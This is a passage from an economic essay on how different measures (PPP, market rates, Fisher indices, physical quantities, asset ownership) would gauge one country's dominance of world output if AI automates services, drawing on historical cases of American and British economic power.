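Switching from market rates to PPP changes other countries' output figures but not the American one, because PPP values everyone's output at prices comparable to American ones. In April the IMF put world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at PPP, so the switch cuts the American share to about 14%. China's output roughly doubles, because prices there are on average a little under half of American prices.

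The economists Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson each explained in 1964 why services are cheaper in poorer countries. Trade keeps car prices similar everywhere, but haircuts are rarely traded between countries. Suppose workers in a rich country make cars ten times as fast as workers in a poor one, while barbers in both countries are equally fast. The rich country's car factories can pay ten times the wage. Its barbers could work in those factories, so they must earn about as much, and a haircut costs ten times as much as in the poor country. At market exchange rates, one haircut in the rich country therefore counts as much as ten in the poor country, whereas at PPP each haircut counts the same.

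AI could reverse this pattern. If the richest country automated its services first, services might become cheaper there than anywhere else. Adjusting for PPP would then make that country's economy look larger, rather than smaller as it does for the United States today.

Economists disagree about which currency conversion to use when comparing countries' power. Paul Krugman argued for PPP in a talk at a European Central Bank research conference in September 2026. Frankel (2026) disagrees in *Europe, the US, and China*, pointing out that if the United States and China both want a naval base on a South Pacific island, they compete with dollars and yuan at the current exchange rate. The example is convincing for foreign purchases but less so for what a government buys at home, where low wages make each dollar go further.

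Market exchange rates also fluctuate. A 10% fall in the dollar would cut the American share of world output by about two percentage points even if American production did not change. *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (2026), an Indian government paper, describes PPP as better for long-term comparisons because it avoids distortions from exchange rates and relative prices. PPP does avoid swings in exchange rates, but every PPP figure still depends on a chosen set of relative prices. That choice matters little when two countries have similar prices, but it has an enormous effect on the comparison when AI has made one country's services almost free.

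### Two countries, four answers

Suppose two countries each produce 50 units of goods and 50 units of services, all at a price of 1. They trade goods with each other but not services, so goods cost the same in both countries. AI then raises the first country's service output from 50 units to 5,000 and cuts the price of each unit to 0.01. The second country's output and prices stay the same.

| Prices used | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Rise in services needed for a 99% share |
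|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's current prices | 100 | 100 | 50% | impossible |
| Old prices | 5,050 | 100 | 98% | 197-fold |
| Leader's new prices | 100 | 50.5 | 66% | impossible |
| Fisher index | 10 times the follower's | – | 91% | about 9,800-fold |

The last column assumes that the price of services always falls in proportion as output rises.

At current prices, the leader still earns 50 from goods and 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 from services. The 50% share correctly measures what each country can buy from abroad. Each country's income would buy the same amount of imported copper, and the leader can't exchange its cheap services for more because they aren't traded.

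Old prices, which the follower still has, are the right ones for calculating what it would cost the follower to match the leader using the follower's own methods. That cost is 5,050, or more than 50 years of the follower's entire output.

Conversely, valuing output at the leader's new prices measures what it would cost the leader to produce everything the follower does. The follower's 50 units of services would cost the leader only 0.5, but the follower's goods would still cost 50. The leader would therefore need about half of its economy to replace the follower's, and further progress in services could not reduce that below half. By this measure, the leader's share can never exceed two thirds.

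The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two comparisons. The leader's output is 50.5 times the follower's at old prices and 1.98 times at new prices, so the index is √(50.5 × 1.98) = 10, and the leader's share of their combined output is 10/11, or 91%. The index treats both countries alike, and the World Bank's price-comparison programme builds its PPP figures from indices of this kind. The Fisher index also measures living standards correctly if people always spend half their income on services. A hundredfold increase in services then makes them √100, or ten, times better off.

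These answers differ so much only because AI improved services but not goods. If the output of both had risen a hundredfold at unchanged prices, the leader's share would be 99% by every measure. The choice of measure therefore matters most when AGI does only cognitive work, and would matter less as robots took over physical work too. Even then, current-price figures would give the leader a smaller share if its export prices fell.

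### Spending shifts to whatever stays expensive

When productivity rises in only part of an economy, what the rest produces becomes relatively more expensive, as the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in his time, but musicians' wages have to keep up with factory wages, so concerts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people don't buy much more of what has become cheap, they spend a growing share of their money on everything else.

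Mechanised farming shows most clearly that share of the economy can be a misleading measure of success. Farming employed 43% of American workers in 1860 and 1.2% in 2015, according to figures that the Council of Economic Advisers cites, but American farms produced far more food in 2015.

The same could happen to automated services. In the example, the price of services falls exactly as fast as the quantity rises, which implies an elasticity of substitution of one between goods and services. With an elasticity of 0.5, people would buy a hundred times as many services only if the price fell 10,000-fold. The leader's income from services would drop from 50 to 0.5, and its share of output at current prices would fall from 50% to 34%, even though it produced more than before. In practice, its service workers would move into making goods, which would bring the share back towards 50%.

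The Fisher index also works poorly at that lower elasticity. It would still put the leader's share of output at 88%, about seven times the follower's, but the leader's people would be only about twice as well off because they would have little use for so many extra services. Comparing the leader with itself one year at a time gives a better answer, since each year's prices then apply only to that year's change.

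Growth calculated this way would slow as services got cheaper. Suppose the volume of services doubles every year while the output of goods grows by 2%. Measured growth is about 51% a year when services take half of all spending, but about 3% when they take 1%. AI would be improving as fast as ever, but in services that people no longer spent much on. An index that kept using the old prices would show growth of nearly 100% a year indefinitely.

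Valuing AI services at the prices people charged before AI can absurdly overstate a country's output. Suppose a human translator charges $50 a page and a country's AI translates two trillion pages a year for almost nothing. At the human translator's price, that work would be worth $100 trillion, close to the present output of the whole world. But most of those pages are restaurant reviews and instruction manuals that hardly anyone would have paid $50 a page to translate.

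Official figures can also err in the other direction. In a 1996 study, William Nordhaus measured the price of light itself instead of the prices of candles, lamps and bulbs. In 1800 an ordinary worker had to work more than five hours to buy as much candlelight as a 60-watt bulb gives in an hour and a quarter. By 1992 the same amount of light took less than half a second of work. Conventional price indices left out most of this fall because they recorded the price of each lamp and not how much more light each new kind gave. Nordhaus estimated that they had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of roughly a thousand.

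New products are even harder to account for because they have no earlier price to compare with. In principle, economists can estimate the price at which nobody would have bought the product and treat its arrival as a fall from that price. For a cure for dementia, that estimate would be little more than a guess. And if only one country has the cure, the other has no price for it to use in a PPP comparison.

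AI services create two further problems for PPP figures. Frankel notes that the World Bank's programme collects prices only every few years, and AI could greatly change service prices between surveys. For public health care and education, the programme relies heavily on the wages of doctors and teachers, since patients and pupils often pay no market price. A country that replaced most of its doctors with better AI might then appear to have cut its health care.

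### When power moves before output does

The Council of Economic Advisers tracks AI investment, performance and adoption rather than productivity, which it treats as a lagging indicator. It notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s, and that firms need time to reorganise around a new technology.

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the world could pass a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, before world output accelerates at all. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth the price to a political faction that wants good advice. Transforming the economy also requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms,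 which might take years longer than winning a political struggle or a war.

Another of his scenarios bears more directly on national dominance. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research for themselves, so technology that could have raised output never reaches the market. GDP would barely reflect the value of that research. Most countries broadly follow the 2008 international standard for national accounts, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Under that standard, research that a company does for its own use normally enters GDP at cost, so a laboratory that spent $1 billion on a discovery worth $1 trillion would add about $1 billion to GDP that year.

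Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European expansion. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but by his reading world output accelerated only around 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader objected that world population growth had already sped up by then, to 0.18% a year. Kokotajlo accepted there that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, since growth should accelerate in those countries first, but he thought most of his points still held.

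He makes a good case that output is a poor early warning, but that doesn't mean a country could outgrow the world without its output showing it. In most of his scenarios, power comes from politics, conquest or secrecy rather than economic growth. A country that hoarded its technology might be very powerful, but it would not yet be producing most of what the world consumes.

### Net resources and national capability

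The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *Unrivaled* (2018) that GDP exaggerates the power of populous countries, because they use up much of their output feeding, policing and protecting their own people. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, he subtracts each country's liabilities from its assets. He also uses a simpler index, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) applies that formula to GDP forecasts at PPP, though the result counts for under 1% of the institute's overall power index.

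China has a larger GDP than the United States at purchasing power parity (PPP), but multiplying each country's GDP by its GDP per person reverses the ranking. Using populations of 340 million for the United States and 1.4 billion for China, the United States scores about 2.2 times as high as China at PPP and more than nine times as high at market exchange rates.

Multiplying GDP by GDP per capita would be misleading in an automated economy. If a country of 10 million produced as much as the United States, it would score 34 times as high. Suppose each country produced $30 trillion a year and needed $10,000 per person to support its people. The small country would have $29.9 trillion left over and the United States $26.6 trillion, a difference of about 12%. Beckley's idea of subtracting costs still makes sense when machines do the work, but the multiplication greatly exaggerates the small country's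 advantage. It also exaggerates leads between countries of equal population, since ten times the output gives a hundred times the score.

The Composite Index of National Capability has the opposite fault. It comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic database on international conflict, and averages each country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. Suppose an automated United States made 99% of the world's steel and used 99% of its energy, but kept roughly its present share of the other four: about 4% of population, 6% of urban population, 35% of military spending and 5% of military personnel. Its score would be only about 41%. Three of the six measures count people, so a country could automate everything and still rank as one power among several.

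### Counting machines and power stations

Physical quantities avoid the problem of prices, but each measures only part of an economy. The table uses the output figures above, Epoch AI's estimate of computing power, and 2024 figures for electricity from the research group Ember and for steel and robotics from those industries' trade associations.

| Measure | United States' share of world total | China's share |
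|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | 10% |
| Output at market exchange rates | 25% | 17% |
| Output at PPP | 14% | 20% |
| Electricity generation | 14% | 33% |
| New industrial robots | 6% | 54% |
| Steel production | 4% | 53% |

Computing power is the best guide to how much cognitive work a country's AI can do, but software also matters. A country whose models needed a tenth of the computation for the same work could match a rival with ten times as many chips. Computing power also doesn't measure a country's ability to act on its AI's advice. A country with 72% of the world's chips and 6% of its new robots would have plenty of designs but depend on foreigners to build them.

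Electricity use rises with nearly everything an automated economy does, from running chips to smelting metal, and it is hard to hide. A leading country that multiplied its machines a hundredfold would almost certainly use far more electricity. But this measure would understate the country's growth if its efficiency improved, and it would overstate the strength of any country that wasted power.

Steel production would rise as the country rushed to build factories and power lines, then level off once it had built most of them or switched to other materials. It would not capture software or medicine. Steel was a suitable measure of industrial strength in the age of railways and battleships, which is probably why the national capability index includes it.

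Robots come closest to the capital in the growth models, where machines build more machines. The difficulty is that industry counts treat a simple arm that moves boxes and a machine that could assemble another robot as one unit each. More useful would be the time a country's machines take to produce their own replacements and double in number, including the chips and power plants they need. A country whose machine stock doubled every six months would soon overtake one with ten times as many machines and a doubling time of five years. (It would take a little under two years.)

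### Which measure fits which claim

Consumption per person at PPP is the appropriate measure of whether people in the leading country live far better than others. GDP would exaggerate their living standards, since an automated economy might put more than half of its output into new machines. After large price changes, statisticians should also publish the comparison at each country's prices separately. If people in the leading country are 50 times better off at one country's prices but only twice as well off at the other's, the size of the lead is less certain than the geometric average of ten suggests.

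A country's ability to buy imports depends on its national income at market exchange rates, which includes profits from abroad and excludes profits that go to foreign owners. This is the right measure of whether the leading country could outbid others for copper or buy ASML. Similarly, the IMF weights countries by PPP when it averages their growth rates but converts trade balances and foreign debts at market rates.

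The best evidence of a country's productive capacity is how many machines, chips and power plants it can make each year, and how quickly that number doubles. Davidson's claim that one country could produce more than 99% of global output is about productive capacity, because his argument depends on output that a country can use to produce more output. In the two-country example, the leader has 98% of output measured at old prices but makes only half of the goods. If those goods include machines and power plants, the leader has no head start in building more of them.

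## Could a temporary lead become lasting control of assets?

The residents of the leading country could own more or less than the machines and power plants inside its borders. They would own less if foreigners held shares in its companies, and they might own much more if they had bought mines and factories abroad. Ownership can outlast a technological lead. A country that used its head start to gain control of land, minerals or sunlight would still have them after its followers had copied all its techniques.

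### Who would receive the profits of an American boom?

GDP doesn't depend on who owns a country's factories, but national income does. For the United States the two are almost equal. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *2026 Annual Update of the U.S. International Economic Accounts* (2026), Americans received $1,530 billion from abroad in 2025, mostly in profits, dividends and interest, and foreigners received $1,578 billion from the United States. The difference is less than 0.2% of GDP.

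Ownership is much less evenly balanced. The BEA's *International Transactions* (2026) reports that in June 2026 foreigners' claims on the United States exceeded Americans' claims abroad by $22.4 trillion, more than two thirds of a year's US output. National income excludes much of what foreigners gain from these claims because it doesn't count increases in share prices.

Foreigners owned 18% of American equities in June 2025, up from 11% in 2008, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026). That excludes direct investment, such as a Japanese carmaker's American factories. With direct investment included, the share is about 40%, according to the economist Andrew Atkeson in the American Economic Association's *Understanding the US net foreign asset position* (2025). His figure may now be too high. In 2026 the BEA cut its estimate of the country's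 net debt to foreigners by $5.7 trillion, mainly because it changed how it values foreign-owned companies in the United States. The cut equals about 5% of the value of all American shares, so the foreign-owned share may be closer to a third.

If American output rose tenfold, to $330 trillion a year, while output in the rest of the world stayed at about $95 trillion, the United States would produce 78% of world output. If machines also did all the work in the United States, their owners would receive all the income from that work, so the country's share of world income would depend on who owned the machines.

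| Foreign-owned share of American machines | American share of world income |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| 18% | 64% |
| One third | 52% |
| 40% | 47% |

If foreigners owned a third, they would receive $110 trillion a year from the United States, more than their own countries produced. The American government could keep more of that money at home with a 50% tax on profits. If it spent the revenue on Americans, their share of world income would rise from 52% to 65%.

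Most of the foreign income would go to countries that are already rich. According to the U.S. Treasury, investors in advanced economies hold $26.4 trillion of American securities, while those in emerging economies hold only $4.7 trillion. Foreign shareholding would therefore benefit Japan or Norway much more than Malawi.

Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2021), in *The End of Privilege*, calculated that the value of American companies had risen by 150% of GDP in about a decade. Foreigners owned roughly 30% of the shares, so their gain was about 45% of GDP. In the published version, Atkeson and colleagues attribute most of the fall in America's net foreign assets since 2007 to this rise in company values.

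They also conclude that the rise has been quite bad for a typical American household. Atkeson explains in the interview that profits rose mainly because workers received a smaller share of what companies produced, and part of those profits went abroad. AI could have the same effect if it shifted income from wages to profits without raising output much. But if output rose tenfold, Americans as a group would gain even if foreigners took a third of it.

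### Why capital might flow to the leader

Investors prefer to put their money where machines yield the highest returns, which for a time would probably be the leader's economy. Peck (2026) reports in *Foreign investors are loving the U.S. stock market* that foreigners bought a record $426 billion of American shares and investment funds in the second quarter of 2026. The AI boom was one of the attractions.

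These purchases finance the American current-account deficit, which is roughly how much more the country spends abroad than it earns from abroad. To cover the deficit, Americans have to sell foreigners more assets than they buy from them. The deficit was 3.0% of GDP in the second quarter, and the IMF's *Rising global imbalances underscore need to confront domestic distortions* (2026) describes it as by far the world's largest.

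An inflow like this would help the leader grow but reduce the share of its economy that it owns. In the earlier example, an automated economy saves 20% of its output and grows by 30% a year. If foreigners added investment worth 3% of output, growth would rise to about 35%, and foreigners would own 13% of the new machines (3 out of every 23). The followers would have fewer new machines at home but would own some of the leader's.

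The leader gets the extra growth only if it spends the foreign money on machines. Milesi-Ferretti (2026) attributes the strong American demand behind the deficit partly to AI investment, but also to very expansionary fiscal policy. When foreign money pays for government spending or consumption, the country gives up ownership of assets without gaining any productive capacity.

A foreign pension fund that bought 1% of the leader's machines early and reinvested all its profits could keep about 1%, even if its own country's economy didn't grow. Buying in later would be much harder. Once the leader produced $330 trillion a year and invested a fifth of it, the rest of the world could finance only about a quarter of the leader's new machines, even if it invested all its savings there.

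Foreign owners also depend on the leading country's government to respect their claims. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and the leading country could do the same to foreign shareholders' assets. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) argues that political distance and investment screening already restrict capital flows for AI. Countries behind in AI are more exposed to these barriers because they need foreign capital and technology to catch up.

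### Could the leader buy up the rest of the world?

Davidson asks in the Forethought essay whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital, but doesn't answer. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models one way this could happen, in which British companies pay a foreign owner to use its AI and the owner spends the fees on British shares. If the fees are about an eighth of British output, the owner ends up with around 70% of the country's capital. If they grow to a quarter of output or more as automation advances, its share rises towards 100%.

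Residents would lose the income from whatever they sold. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) limits their consumption to output minus the income paid to foreign owners. If a country produced 100, its capital earned 60 and foreigners owned half of that capital, foreigners would receive 30 and residents would have 70. Wossnig finds that taxing AI fees where the customers are located would slow the transfer, but that foreign owners would not pay a wealth tax on British residents.

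However, Wossnig's model values shares at what the companies' assets cost, so the share price doesn't rise when the foreign owner buys more. Real sellers would ask for more. A simple formula for the price of a mine is D/(r − g), where D is its yearly profit, r is the return investors require and g is the expected growth of profits. A mine that earns $1 billion a year is worth $20 billion if r is 8% and g is 3%. If its owners expect the leader's demand to raise profits by 6% a year, they will want $50 billion. The price would return to $20 billion if investors also came to require 11%, which is possible because explosive growth would raise the returns on other investments too.

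The leader would therefore get a bargain mainly when it foresaw a boom that the sellers didn't, probably before explosive growth was obvious. Factories are less likely to become expensive, since nobody would pay much more for one than it costs to build another. But they may soon be obsolete, while land and ore deposits would last longer, so buying factories is a poor way to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

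At unchanged prices, a fast-growing leader could afford to buy the rest of the world's physical capital, which is worth roughly $300 trillion. If the United States spent a tenth of its output on foreign assets each year, it would have spent that much after about 45 years of 3% growth, or 13 years of 30% growth. To pay from its own earnings, however, it would need a current-account surplus of 10% of GDP instead of a 3% deficit. It would have to sell far more abroad, which could push down the prices of its exports.

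The leader's companies could avoid this by paying with their own shares. If a company worth $200 billion bought a $100 billion mining company with new shares, the sellers would own a third of the combined company. The buyer's managers might control the mines, but a third of the profits, including those from AI, would go to the sellers. Sellers who took cash could also buy shares in the leader's companies, so only those who spent the money on other things would lose their stake in the world's growth.

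Governments can block foreign purchases or limit what the buyer controls. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government obtained a "golden share" that lets it veto decisions such as closing plants. Later that year the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then restricted exports of the company's chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it this control.

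A host government could also seize foreign-owned mines outright. If the chance of seizure were 5% a year, a mine's owner would have about an even chance of still holding it after 14 years. That might not deter a company that expected to recover its money in three years, but it would make foreign mines an uncertain basis for permanent dominance.

Britain kept its foreign investments after it lost its industrial lead, but not for very long. In 1913 British investors owned roughly two fifths of the world's foreign investment, and income from these holdings added about 9% to Britain's domestic output. Much of the money was in government bonds and railway securities, which paid an income but often gave little control. Britain sold more than £1 billion of foreign assets to help pay for the Second World War, and Argentina nationalised its British-owned railways in 1948.

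### Resources that nobody owns

A country could avoid buying from anyone if it took resources that had no owner. Davidson calls this the "Grabbing New Resources Argument" and mentions the high seas and patents, but focuses mainly on space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If technology could capture the rest, and raw materials didn't run short, output could rise about a billionfold.

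Suppose first that countries take these resources in proportion to their output. In Davidson's example, the United States has reached 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Technology eventually reaches its limits, American growth stops and the other countries catch up. If output then depended on how much land each country had, the American share could fall to about 6%. But if the United States had taken 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, it could keep about 90% of output permanently. Proportional division can't create a lead, though, since a country with 26% of output would get only 26% of the resources.

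Competition for resources would create dominance only if it were closer to winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the resources. Davidson finds this plausible but leaves the question open. A head start could have this effect if machines in space built more machines. Suppose two countries start with equal numbers of solar collectors, each able to double its stock every year, but one starts five years earlier. The earlier country will always have 32 times as many collectors as the other, so it will hold 97% of them when all the sunlight is being collected.

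The later country would have plenty of time to respond. Going from a billionth of the sun's energy to all of it takes about 30 doublings, so 25 years would remain when the second country began. If it could double its collectors every ten months instead of every twelve, it would catch up just as all the sunlight was being collected. It could also negotiate or try to stop the leader. Davidson notes that other countries might resist if they foresaw that the leader would otherwise be able to dominate them, although the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

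International law forbids the simplest way of claiming these resources. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have joined, bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

The treaty is unclear on whether a company may own what it extracts. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell material they take from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Critics reply that a government granting rights to mine an asteroid is already treating the asteroid as its own. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would make the Moon's resources the "common heritage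 of mankind", but few countries have ratified it, none of them a major space power.

Sunlight fits the fishing comparison less well. Collecting it doesn't remove anything from a particular place, but enough collectors around the sun would leave no light for anyone else, which looks a lot like appropriation by use. In any case, the treaty would be a weak barrier against a determined leader, because a country can withdraw with a year's notice and no court can force it to comply. The treaty may be most useful to followers as a reason to object early, while the leader still needs their trade.

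Davidson's other examples offer less permanent control. Patents usually expire after 20 years. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars countries from claiming the deep seabed, but the United States has never joined it and began promoting seabed mining under its own law in 2025.

### Would a dominant share of output amount to hegemony?

A country that owned most of the world's assets still might not be able to make others obey it, for example by changing their laws or alliances. Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage does not include the power to compel other countries.

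If a large economic lead were enough to control other countries, it should have been enough for the United States after the Second World War. The country produced about 27% of world output in 1950, on Maddison's estimates, and about 45% of the world's manufactures in 1953, on Bairoch's. Much of Europe needed American dollars to buy food, fuel and machinery.

American financial pressure worked best on countries that depended on American money. In 1956, after Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States blocked financial support for the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. But the pressure didn't always produce the result the United States wanted. In 1946, as a condition of a $3.75 billion American loan, Britain promised to let foreigners exchange pounds earned from current trade for dollars. It did so in July 1947, lost reserves rapidly and stopped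 after five weeks.

American money had much less effect on governments that were willing to do without it. The Soviet Union turned down Marshall Plan aid in 1947 and made its neighbours do the same. The Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949 despite large amounts of American aid to their opponents. Even France, which had accepted Marshall aid, left NATO's military command in 1966.

A country also has to want to lead. The United States already made about two fifths of the world's manufactures in the late 1920s, but it raised tariffs in 1930 and did little to keep the world economy open. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so deep partly because Britain could no longer lead and the United States was not yet willing to take its place.

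All of these cases involve a country with far less than 90% of world output, so they may understate what a future leader could do. The United States spent roughly 1% of its output a year on the Marshall Plan. By giving away the same share, a country with 90% of world output could raise everyone else's income by 9%, and a country with 99% could roughly double it. Most governments would find that hard to refuse, especially if their neighbours had accepted. A government that feared for its own survival might still refuse, as the Soviet Union did, and the leader could not then pressure it by threatening to withdraw aid, because it would not be receiving any.
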